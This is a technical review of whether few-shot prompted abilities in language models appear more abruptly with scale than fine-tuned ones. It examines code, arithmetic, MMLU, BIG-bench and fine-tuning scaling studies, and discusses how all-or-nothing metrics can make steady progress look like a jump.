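They found no upward jump on any task with any prompt. The root mean square distances were below 0.06 for bug fixing and below 0.05 for translation. In a variant with slightly altered bug-fixing inputs, one prompt gave distances of 0.104 and 0.115, just over the threshold, but this was because the largest model's score fell. It wrote one-line comments where the test expected code.

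This is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems, because the rule can miss very large ones. Suppose the three smaller models score zero and the largest, with 16.1 billion parameters, scores Y. When model size is plotted on a linear scale, the largest model lies far to the right of the others, so the fitted line passes close to its score. The mean absolute error is then only 0.12Y and the root mean square error 0.147Y, so the result would count as emergence only if Y exceeded 83% on the first measure or 68% on the second. A jump from 0 to 60% would not count. Neither would the MBPP jump, because the three models in that example lie only about 0.02 from their best-fitting line.

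Exact-match scores were also at or near zero almost everywhere, so by that measure the models could barely do the tasks at any size. The researchers acknowledge that emergence might appear only in larger models or with better prompts. They used no fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether fine-tuned scores would have been smoother.

### Base models and released models in 2026

MBPP is now too easy to distinguish strong models. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 67.2% to 86.0% for ten recent base models, which have been pretrained but haven't gone through the later stages that prepare a model for users. One harder version, MBPP+, adds an average of 104 tests to each problem, according to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

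Attention has moved to tests in which a model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing a whole software project. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must resolve a real problem report, and the released versions of the ten models score between 38.8% and 80.6%. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) notes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that developers are already switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that FrontierCode, another newer test, gives a submission zero if it fails any essential criterion.

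These scores mostly belong to models that are both fine-tuned and prompted. *Position* (2025) describes how developers usually follow pretraining with post-training, in which they train the model on instructions paired with good answers and then on preferences between answers. Post-training often includes coding problems. The study that describes MBPP+ trains its models on APPS+, a version of APPS, so a model with such training is no longer merely prompted when tested on APPS. Even in 2021, the distinction between prompted and fine-tuned models was not perfectly clear, since the GPT-3 model that Hendrycks and colleagues prompted came from OpenAI's "Instruct" series.

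*L2CEval* (Ni, Yin and colleagues, 2024) shows how post-training and the prompt interact on MBPP itself. It compares LLaMA, Meta's family of base models, with Alpaca, Stanford's instruction-tuned version of the same models. Each model gave one answer per problem.

| Model and prompt | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no worked examples | 5.0% | 2.2% | 20.6% |
| LLaMA, three examples | 16.6% | 22.8% | 26.6% |
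| Alpaca, no worked examples | 13.2% | 7.2% | 27.2% |
| Alpaca, three examples | 14.4% | 23.4% | 32.0% |

Without worked examples, both families' scores dipped and then jumped as model size increased, but with three examples they rose steadily. Instruction tuning raised the zero-shot scores without removing the jump. Few-shot prompting therefore produced the smoother curve here, although three model sizes are too few to generalise from.

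On agent tasks, base models now score far below released models, but a model that scores zero can still have considerable coding ability. Yu and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, and five solved nothing, though their post-trained versions score up to 80.6%. The main obstacle was operating the tools, because base models often can't produce a correctly formed command. When the base models instead continued from the opening steps of another model's successful attempt, the best of them solved 83.7% of the selected tasks at least once in 32 tries.

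The sixth base model, Qwen-3.5-35B, solved 20.2% of the tasks unaided. Yu and colleagues think this score more plausibly reflects familiarity with the format of agent tasks than better coding ability, since the model's post-trained version ranks only fourth of the six. On a plot of base-model scores, that familiarity would look like a sudden new ability.

It also shows that "base" is no longer a clearly defined category. Many developers add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining data often include code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a version of midtraining that uses records of agents at work and raised the SWE-bench Verified score after later fine-tuning by 3.8 points.

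Repeating the 2021 comparison therefore requires base models of several sizes, with known training data, all fine-tuned in the same way. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models in the same way, and these scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified. But the models come from two developers and do not form a size series. Measuring the prompted scores would also need care. *No Second Run* (2026), which reports base and fine-tuned scores separately, found one model, Gemma-4-26B, so sensitive to the prompt that the researchers tried several set-ups and kept its best score on each benchmark.

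## Sudden few-shot gains in arithmetic and exam questions

Besides the code results, Ganguli and colleagues gave two examples of abrupt gains, both larger and better known. One is GPT-3's score on three-digit addition, and the other is the score of DeepMind's language model Gopher on a multiple-choice exam. Both models used few-shot prompts.

### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

Brown and colleagues tested each of the eight GPT-3 models on 2,000 random sums, worded like "What is 556 plus 497?", with 50 worked examples in the prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct. OpenAI trained every model on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens, whereas in the code experiment the larger models were apparently trained on more text than the smaller ones.

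| Model size (billion parameters) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 0.35 | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 0.76 | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 | 100% | 80.4% |

The three-digit arithmetic scores have a slope ratio of about 16, higher than the 11 in the code example. In log-odds, the ratio falls to about 1.7, and the steepest step is from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, where the score rose from 1% to 8%. The score was clearly rising before the last step, though it remains to be examined how much of the jump comes from scoring.

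That last step covers the 3.75 doublings between 13 and 175 billion parameters, where OpenAI trained no models. A steady climb would have added 19 points per doubling, giving scores of about 28%, 47% and 66% at 26, 52 and 104 billion parameters. A late jump, or an early rise followed by a plateau, would fit the data equally well, so nobody can tell whether models of intermediate size would have shown early signs of the gain.

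The two-digit scores are more informative here because their biggest rise falls between two models of similar size. The score went from 12% at 6.7 billion parameters to 56% at 13 billion, just under a doubling in size. So at least one steep rise in GPT-3's arithmetic is not due to a wide gap between the model sizes tested, though this depends on a single 13-billion-parameter model. That model solved about half of the two-digit additions when three-digit scores were only starting to rise, so an attentive forecaster might have anticipated the later three-digit gains.

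Memorised answers do not explain the rise. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. When the models made mistakes, they often failed to carry a 1, which suggests that they were attempting the calculation.

The number of worked examples affected the shape of the curve. With one example instead of 50, the 13-billion-parameter model's score on three-digit sums rose to 15.4%, while the 175-billion-parameter model's score fell to 65.5%. The one-shot curve has a slope ratio of about 6, so much of the bend in the few-shot curve comes from how these two models responded to the 49 extra examples.

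### Gopher and the MMLU exam

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters, all trained on the same dataset. The largest, Gopher, scored 60% on MMLU with five worked examples per prompt. According to Ganguli and colleagues, every model under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%.

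The gap between the two largest models is even wider here than for GPT-3. The second-largest has 7.1 billion parameters, 5.3 doublings below the largest. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* puts that smaller model at around chance too, so the rise of 30 to 35 points happened somewhere within those doublings. If spread evenly, it is only about 6 or 7 points per doubling. GPT-3 gained slightly more on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, 7.5 points per doubling up to 13 billion parameters, and Jason Wei and his co-authors count that curve as smooth. The MMLU scores do show a late start, since several sizes in a row were near chance, but not a steep rise.

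Other model families do not fill the gap because they also lack intermediate sizes. GPT-3 made a smaller jump, to 43.9%. Chinchilla, another DeepMind family, has models with 7.1 and 70 billion parameters but none in between. The larger model also trained on nearly seven times as many tokens, so it used about 66 times as much training compute.

Even the flat part of such a curve may be a poor measure of what the models can do. On RACE-m, a four-option reading exam for middle-school pupils, the Gopher family scored 26%, 25% and 32% at 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters, and then 75% at 280 billion. GPT-3's few-shot score on the same exam rose gradually, from 42% at 125 million parameters to 58% at 175 billion. The smallest GPT-3 beat a Gopher-family model 57 times its size. The two families had different training text, but that seems very unlikely to explain such a large gap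 in reading scores. A more likely cause is how each group posed and scored the questions.

### How a smooth average can contain a jump

Ganguli and colleagues argue that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. They compare a single task with a single day's weather because each is a small part of an average. Any one task is a tiny fraction of everything the model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly without visibly changing the overall loss.

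The arithmetic is simple. If task k supplies a share $w_k$ of the tokens and has its own loss $L_k$, then

$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k$$

and a change in one task moves the average by only $w_k \, \Delta L_k$. Suppose answers to sums make up one token in a million, and the loss on them falls from 4 nats to 0.2. The model's typical probability for the right answer token goes from 2% to 82%. The average loss falls by less than 0.000004 nats, whereas doubling a model with 1 billion parameters lowers it by about 0.1. Nobody would notice the new ability on the loss curve.

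This shows that jumps are possible, but Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear when or why they happen. The argument also applies to fine-tuning as well as prompting. A task is just as small a part of the pretraining text when a developer fine-tunes for it, so its fine-tuned score could jump too.

The weather comparison also fits MMLU less well than addition, because MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects. If each subject's score rose sharply at a different model size, the average would climb gradually. The 7-billion-parameter models were near chance in all four subject groups, and the four curves had similar shapes, with the largest gains in the humanities and social sciences and the smallest in science and mathematics. Perhaps the subjects depend on a shared skill, such as handling the multiple-choice format, or perhaps their scores rose at different sizes that all lie inside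 the gap.

A task's average score can also stay flat while scores on its easy and hard questions change. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and then improved steadily. The two patterns initially cancelled out, so the average stayed flat.

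### The definition and the list of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) collects such cases and calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For few-shot prompting, this means the score is no better than random up to some scale and well above random beyond it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" judges prompted tasks by their scores, but judges fine-tuning methods and special prompting techniques by whether they improve results. Such a technique counts as emergent if it brings no benefit, or does harm, until the model is large enough. The paper's list of emergent abilities was not designed to show whether fine-tuned scores stay at chance and then jump.

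The main table in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" has ten entries for few-shot prompting and thirteen for techniques. Three of the ten are MMLU results from different model families, and two are GPT-3's results on addition and subtraction. Four more cover recognising toxic comments, answering truthfully, mapping concepts such as compass directions onto a grid described in text, and telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The tenth covers many BIG-bench tasks. The emergence points range from 7.1 to 540 billion parameters, but they are only as exact as the tested model sizes allow. An entry of 280 billion for Gopher means the ability emerged somewhere between 7.1 and 280 billion.

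For BIG-bench, two of the researchers sorted 210 tasks by hand, looking at few-shot results for GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM:

| Pattern | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Near random, then well above (emergent) | 67 |
| Smooth increase | 58 |
| No model better than random | 45 |
| Other, such as too noisy or unrelated to scale | 40 |

Slightly more than half of the tasks with a clear rise were therefore emergent, though the researchers admit that the labels depend on what counts as "near random". Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 emerged only with PaLM, which has just three sizes, each about three doublings larger than the one before. On 14 tasks, PaLM scored above random at 62 billion parameters, although the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. The emergence point therefore depends on the model family as well as the task, and the researchers suggest that better training data or architecture could lower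 it.

They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task show emergence. The categories with the highest shares of emergent tasks included analogies, word meanings and social reasoning, but most categories had fewer than 20 tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, and several simple arithmetic tasks improved smoothly, so GPT-3's famous result on three-digit addition is not typical.

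### Scoring curves for linearity and breakthroughness

BIG-bench's own indices replace such judgements with a calculation. If I is the signed difference between the highest and lowest scores, and $d_i$ are the steps between models adjacent in size, the formulas in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* are

$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(d_i^2)}}, \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median}(d_i^2)}}$$

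For eight models with seven equal steps, both indices are 7. Three of the few-shot curves above give these values:

| Curve | Number of models | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 8 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-3, three-digit addition | 8 | 2.9 | 321 |
| Gopher family, RACE-m | 4 | 2.0 | 7.4 |

The indices clearly separate GPT-3's two curves. But the Gopher family's jump from 32% to 75% has almost the same breakthroughness as GPT-3's steady progress on trivia, because with only three steps the median isn't tiny. Values therefore can't be compared between families with different numbers of models.

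The exact size of the very high value for addition also depends on noise among models that could barely do the task. The median step is 0.25 points, or five sums out of 2,000. If it had been ten sums, breakthroughness would have been 160. The index still shows that most steps were small compared with the total gain.

According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-bench tasks with high breakthroughness included detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and doing arithmetic with modified rules. Wei and his co-authors also labelled the figures of speech and modified arithmetic tasks emergent, but they classed the chemical elements task as smooth, so a task can score high on the breakthroughness index and still look smooth to human readers.

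*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tests copies of models saved during training on 74 BIG-bench tasks, with two worked examples in each prompt. It compares 12 linear tasks with 6 breakthrough tasks, plotting performance against perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Performance on the breakthrough tasks rose strongly once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1 nats, while performance on the linear tasks rose gradually. This difference was to be expected, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves. But the breakthrough tasks also began to improve sharply at a similar loss, which makes it less likely that gaps between model sizes created all of their jumps.

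### No fine-tuned curves, and cases chosen for their jumps

None of this evidence compares prompting with fine-tuning across model sizes. The closest comparisons set a single fine-tuned score beside the scores of prompted models of several sizes. On MMLU, UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering tasks, scored 48.9%, while prompted models of about that size were near chance. On RACE-m, a group of fine-tuned ALBERT models, each with 223 million parameters, reached 93.6%, while the prompted model with 7.1 billion parameters scored 32%.

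Both results suggest that few-shot ability appears at larger sizes than fine-tuned ability, which makes it abrupt in the "late" sense. This comparison needs care because the fine-tuned models have different architectures and training data. Rae and colleagues add that fine-tuned models may exploit statistical quirks of a dataset without reading any better. A single score at one size also can't show whether fine-tuned performance rose more smoothly, since it might have jumped at a size nobody tested.

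The other limit is that Ganguli and colleagues chose their three examples because they showed jumps. The examples can establish that jumps occur, but not how common they are or whether prompting causes them. Brown and colleagues describe relatively smooth scaling on most of their tasks, and their models' few-shot scores on TriviaQA rose with each increase in model size. Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with the best of the smaller models in its family on 152 tasks. Gopher improved the score by more than a quarter on 79 tasks, by less on 57, and not at all on 16.

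Choosing curves for their large last step also favours those in which the second-largest model happened to do badly. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model may be an example, since its few-shot score on three-digit addition was barely half its one-shot score. BIG-bench has a related problem, because the outside contributors who supplied its tasks had reason to prefer ones that existing models could not yet do, and such tasks are more likely to start at chance.

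Selection also affects the comparison between prompted and fine-tuned models, because BIG-bench and the Gopher tests mostly measured prompted ones. Even if prompted and fine-tuned scores jumped equally often, a catalogue drawn from these tests would consist mainly of prompted jumps.

Berti and colleagues describe a broader 2025 study by Sun and Wang that used public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores had no sharp transition with model size on any of the twelve benchmarks. But pooling so many model families would blur jumps that occur at different sizes in each. The sample also mixes pretrained models with fine-tuned ones, so it also can't show whether few-shot abilities appear more abruptly than fine-tuned abilities.

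## Fine-tuned models do not always improve smoothly

Whether few-shot abilities appear more abruptly than fine-tuned ones depends on how both prompted and fine-tuned models scale. Several groups have fine-tuned series of models of different sizes. Some of the resulting scaling curves are almost perfectly regular, while others are flat, jagged or stay at chance until the models reach some minimum size.

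### Nine tasks for small models

Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, trained encoder models ranging from about 12,000 to 85 million parameters. These models read a whole passage at once and classify it or mark part of it instead of writing text. The researchers pretrained each model once, on Wikipedia, and then fine-tuned it five times with different seeds on each of nine English tasks.

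They fitted a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, to the error at each number of parameters. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1. They left the 85-million-parameter model out of the fits so they could test the fits on it.

| Task | What the model must do | Training examples | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Find the answer to a question in a passage | 87,599 | 0.998 |
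| MNLI | Tell whether one sentence follows from another | 98,175 | 0.971 |
| QNLI | Tell whether a sentence answers a question | 104,743 | 0.965 |
| SST-2 | Judge whether a film review is positive | 67,349 | 0.951 |
| RACE | Answer multiple-choice reading questions | 87,866 | 0.916 |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,551 | 0.845 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | As SQuAD 1.1, but some questions have no answer | 130,319 | 0.797 |
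| MRPC | Tell whether two sentences mean the same | 3,668 | 0.763 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 9,427 | 0.749 |

Pretraining loss followed a power law with an R² above 0.99, so the irregularities came from the tasks and the fine-tuning. The fit was poor for all three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples. It was also poor for SQuAD 2.0, which had the largest training set, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that a task's similarity to pretraining also matters. The models were pretrained to fill in missing words, and the four best-fitting tasks are easy to recast in that form. Detecting unanswerable questions, which SQuAD 2.0 includes, is less similar to pretraining. When the researchers scored the SQuAD 2.0 models on answerable questions alone, R² rose from 0.797 to 0.915.

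A low R² can occur without a jump. R² compares the scatter around the line with the total rise, so a nearly flat curve can have a low R² even if its points lie close to the line. Most BoolQ scores stayed near the 62% that a model gets by always giving the more common answer. MRPC has only 408 test examples, which gives each score a standard error of about 2 points.

MRPC does, however, show something close to emergence. Only models with at least four layers (about 0.8 or 3 million parameters, depending on layer width) did significantly better than chance. Fine-tuned abilities can therefore also require a minimum model size, even if it is tiny by the standards of few-shot prompting.

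The fit also depended on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how much each step changes the weights. When Ivgi and colleagues used their largest model's settings at every size, R² on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 0.998 to 0.830. The curve became steeper, with an exponent of −0.30 instead of −0.22, because those settings made the small models perform worse. Poor tuning can make a fine-tuned ability seem to improve faster with scale than it does. On RACE and BoolQ, however, the shared settings gave the better fit.

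The forecasts were more accurate where the fits were good. The researchers used models with up to 6 million parameters to predict the score of the 85-million-parameter model, which is about 14 times larger. On the four tasks with an R² above 0.95, the forecast was within 3% of the actual score. It was off by 9% on RACE, 12% on SQuAD 2.0 and 17.5% on CoLA.

### Too little data to reach the power law

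MBPP's fine-tuning set has 374 problems, about a tenth as many as MRPC's. Austin and colleagues still found the fine-tuned models more evenly spaced than the prompted ones, although one would expect such a small set to produce an irregular curve. Models with billions of parameters bring far more knowledge to a new task than small encoders do, so the threshold of 10,000 examples may not apply to them. Even so, a fine-tuned score based on 374 examples is an unreliable baseline.

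One reason is that small training sets can fall in a range where the usual scaling laws don't hold. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on translation, summarisation and instruction following. Here the axis is the number of fine-tuning examples, D, which ran from 200 to 1.6 million. With plenty of data, the test loss fell roughly as a power law. With little data it fell more slowly, and the curve gradually steepened before it straightened out. Lin and colleagues fitted both phases with

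$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, B sets the height of the curve, and β sets its eventual steepness. The new term, D_l, represents what the model already learned about the task in pretraining. New examples make little difference until $D^{\beta}$ is large compared with D_l.

With invented values of 100 for D_l and 0.5 for β, going from 200 to 800 examples removes only 11% of the loss above E, while going from 400,000 to 1.6 million removes 46%. A pure power law with the same β would remove half in both cases. The new formula's typical error was 0.007 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.036 for the older law, which has the same number of adjustable values.

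The phase transition that Lin and colleagues describe is a gradual bend in the loss, not a sudden gain in ability. It matters for scaling with model size because stronger pretrained models reached the power law with fewer examples. If all models are fine-tuned on the same 374 problems, some may be past the bend and others not, so the benefit of fine-tuning could vary unevenly from one size to the next. Whether this happened on MBPP is unknown, because Lin and colleagues did not test code writing or models above 7 billion parameters.

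### School mathematics, prompted and fine-tuned

GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems, offers a closer comparison with prompting. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), its creators, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes, three times each, on about 7,500 problems with written solutions. They estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, assuming that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of model size.

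The model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6%, but only 5.2% when the researchers trained it to give the answer directly, without intermediate steps. A fairly small fine-tuned model could therefore make good use of written reasoning. By contrast, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models (2022)* reports that worked examples with written steps improved prompted performance only in models with around 100 billion parameters. This fits the "late" sense of abruptness, but the two results are hard to compare exactly because Cobbe and colleagues also gave their models a calculator.

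Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) provide a better-matched pair of curves in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned the LLaMA models on GSM8K and compared the results with the few-shot scores that LLaMA's developers had published. They also repeated the fine-tuning on fractions of the training set. All the fine-tuned scores below come from three passes through the data.

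| LLaMA size (billion parameters) | Prompted, 8 examples | Fine-tuned, about 230 examples | Fine-tuned, about 1,850 | Fine-tuned, about 7,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11.0% | 7.8% | 22.7% | 35.9% |
| 13 | 17.8% | 0.0% | 27.4% | 43.0% |
| 33 | 35.6% | 25.3% | 44.6% | 54.6% |
| 65 | 50.9% | 28.9% | 50.4% | 59.3% |

With the full training set, both curves are fairly regular, but the prompted one is steeper, gaining about 12 points per doubling of model size against 7 for the fine-tuned one. The prompted curve's total rise is still more than twice as large in log-odds, so fine-tuned scores having less room to grow doesn't fully explain the difference. The slope ratios are 1.4 for prompting and 0.6 for fine-tuning, and neither curve jumps. Yuan and colleagues found that both kinds of score rose roughly in a straight line as pretraining loss fell, with prompted scores again rising faster,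 although they warn that losses from different model families are not strictly comparable.

Fine-tuning LLaMA models on about 1,850 problems added 12, 10 and 9 points for the three smaller models and nothing for the largest. The benefit of fine-tuning also nearly vanished at the largest size on MBPP. The LLaMA results make it more plausible that a limited training set adds little to a model that already does well with a good prompt, although chance seemed the most likely explanation when MBPP was the only example. Yuan and colleagues found more generally that better models needed more fine-tuning data to beat their own prompted scores.

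With only 230 examples, the fine-tuned curve is less regular than the few-shot one. The 13-billion-parameter model solved nothing, while the 33-billion-parameter model scored 25%. Most of this irregularity came from the training schedule. Each weight update used 128 problems, so three passes through the 230 problems gave only about six updates. After 96 passes, the scores were 9.5, 8.6, 18.6 and 25.2%, and dipped only slightly. Austin and colleagues trained for 100 steps on MBPP, so their models were less at risk of having too few updates.

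A smooth trend in fine-tuned scores can also mislead. The 6-billion-parameter model's score and the estimate of 10¹⁶ parameters imply a gain of about 2.9 points per doubling of parameters, which would give a 65-billion-parameter GPT-3 a score of about 30%. The fine-tuned LLaMA of that size scored 59%. The straight line described only one family of models, and later models with better pretraining scored above it.

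### Flat curves on new combinations

On some tasks, larger fine-tuned models are no better than smaller ones. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) studied models that translate ordinary sentences into formal queries or commands. Their main tests required compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model might be trained on requests to schedule meetings and questions about who someone's manager is, then tested on a request to schedule a meeting with the user's manager.

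The group fine-tuned five sizes of T5, a Google model family, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They prompted PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters with training examples that resembled each test request. An output counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The scores below are averages over each dataset's tests of new combinations. For SMCalFlow-CS, they cover only the requests that mix two domains.

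| Dataset | T5 60M, fine-tuned | T5 11B, fine-tuned | PaLM 8B, prompted | PaLM 62B, prompted | PaLM 540B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS (sentence meanings) | 88.7% | 89.8% | 32.1% | 44.8% | 58.8% |
| CFQ (database queries) | 27.8% | 36.7% | 1.0% | 4.3% | 8.4% |
| GeoQuery (geography questions) | 70.4% | 69.8% | 35.2% | 55.8% | 68.4% |
| SMCalFlow-CS (calendar requests) | 37.4% | 34.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 7.1% |

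The few-shot prompted scores rose steadily with every increase in model size, with slope ratios between 0.6 and 2.0. But the smallest fine-tuned T5, with 60 million parameters, had a higher average score on all four datasets than the largest prompted PaLM, which is 9,000 times its size. PaLM did better on some individual tests. For example, on GeoQuery questions longer than those in training, the largest PaLM scored 57.9% and the smallest T5 scored 40.3%.

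Fine-tuned scores clearly improved with size only on CFQ, and even there T5 peaked at 3 billion parameters. The architecture was not the main cause of the flat scores. Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned the two smaller PaLM models, and on GeoQuery the fine-tuned average rose by only 1 point between 8 and 62 billion parameters, while the prompted average rose by 21.

Larger fine-tuned models wrote better-formed queries but followed patterns in the training data more closely, which may explain why size helped so little. When asked to set up a meeting "with my team", the smallest T5 correctly looked up the user's team, while the largest created an event called "Team Meeting". On one GeoQuery test, 72% of the largest T5's errors contained a three-symbol sequence that was more common in the training data than the correct one.

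Qiu and colleagues also tested prompt tuning, a method between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains only 100 artificial tokens placed before the input. The comparison with fine-tuning is unusually well controlled because both methods used the same T5 models and training examples. On CFQ questions similar to those in training, the fine-tuned models all scored above 99%, while the prompt-tuned models scored 0, 4, 38, 92 and 98%, from smallest to largest. On calendar requests that mixed domains, with 32 such examples in training, prompt tuning scored zero at the four smaller sizes and 23.6% at 11 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models all scored between 57 and 62%.

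Freezing the weights therefore made the ability appear later and more steeply. This supports the idea behind the few-shot claim, although prompt tuning is a form of training, not few-shot prompting. The evidence is also limited because the group ran each test once and chose the prompt-tuning settings on the 3-billion-parameter model. Those settings may have worsened the smaller models' results, as borrowed settings did in the experiments by Ivgi and colleagues.

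### When fine-tuned curves are smooth

Plentiful data and careful tuning seem to matter most for smooth improvement, especially in small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* shows that a smooth curve can require extensive tuning, although its evidence is from pretraining loss, not fine-tuning. In models of 4 to 34 million parameters, no scaling law was visible with 4 combinations of settings per model size, but the law was accurate with 256. Few fine-tuning studies try so many combinations, so some of the roughness in their curves probably comes from the settings.

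Fine-tuned models also gain more from scale when the test data resemble the training data. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models (2026)* reports results for four fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each doubling of size cut the loss by about 16% on data like the training set but by only about 5% on rephrased questions, though that decline was still smooth. Larger models can still do worse on familiar kinds of questions if the training set is small. When Qiu and colleagues cut CFQ's training set from about 96,000 examples to 1,000, the scores of fine-tuned T5 models fell with size even on questions like those in the training set.

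Very long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune, which is another complication when scale is measured by training compute. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though the untuned model kept improving throughout. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such decline. In the *EvoLM* (2025) experiments, the gains after fine-tuning levelled off much earlier, at about 80 to 160 pretraining tokens per parameter. The whole pretraining dataset that Austin and colleagues describe holds only about 20 tokens per parameter of their largest model, so overtraining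 is unlikely to explain the missing gain at 137 billion parameters.

Within a less extreme range, the link between pretraining and later performance can be regular. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training (2026)* reports on 14 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, then fine-tuned on mathematics and trained on it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Lower pretraining loss consistently went with a higher final score. Conditions were favourable, since 70% of the pretraining text was mathematical, as were the fine-tuning data. For MBPP, code made up a tiny share of the pretraining data, and the fine-tuning set was also tiny. MathQA-Python has a much larger training set, so it would allow a fairer comparison of the shapes of the few-shot and fine-tuned curves.

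## How much of a jump comes from the metric

Most of the scores compared so far come from all-or-nothing metrics, which give no credit for a partly correct answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. The same progress should look steady on continuous metrics, which change slightly when the model changes slightly.

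### From single tokens to whole answers

The argument starts with a family of models whose loss on a task falls smoothly with size. Let ℓ be the average loss per token of the correct answer and N the number of parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law as an illustration:

$$\ell(N) = (c/N)^{a}$$

Here c and a are positive constants. The probability of getting one token right is $p = e^{-\ell}$, which also rises smoothly. An answer of L tokens counts only if every token is right. If errors at different tokens are independent, the chance of that is

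$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L = e^{-L\ell}$$

A more gradual metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, the distance is roughly L(1 − p), so it falls in a straight line as p rises.

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | All 5 tokens right | All 10 tokens right |
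|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 32.8% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 59.0% | 34.9% |

If each row is one doubling of model size, the slope ratio is 1 for the number of wrong tokens, 2.7 for five-token answers and 6.8 for ten-token answers. The MBPP worked example had a ratio of 6.7 after the correction for training compute. A slope ratio that large can therefore appear even when the underlying skill improves at a steady rate.

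Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, and in practice mistakes tend to cluster. A model that gets every token right on half the problems has a per-token accuracy of at least 50%. It scores 50%, not the 0.1% that the formula gives for a per-token accuracy of 50%. Where errors cluster like this, the true curve bends less than the formula implies.

Under this power law, increasing L moves the accuracy curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without changing its shape. Longer answers therefore make an ability appear later, but don't make it rise faster per doubling of model size. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the thresholds as sharper for longer chains of steps. They do look sharper within a fixed range of model sizes, because the score stays near zero for more of that range.

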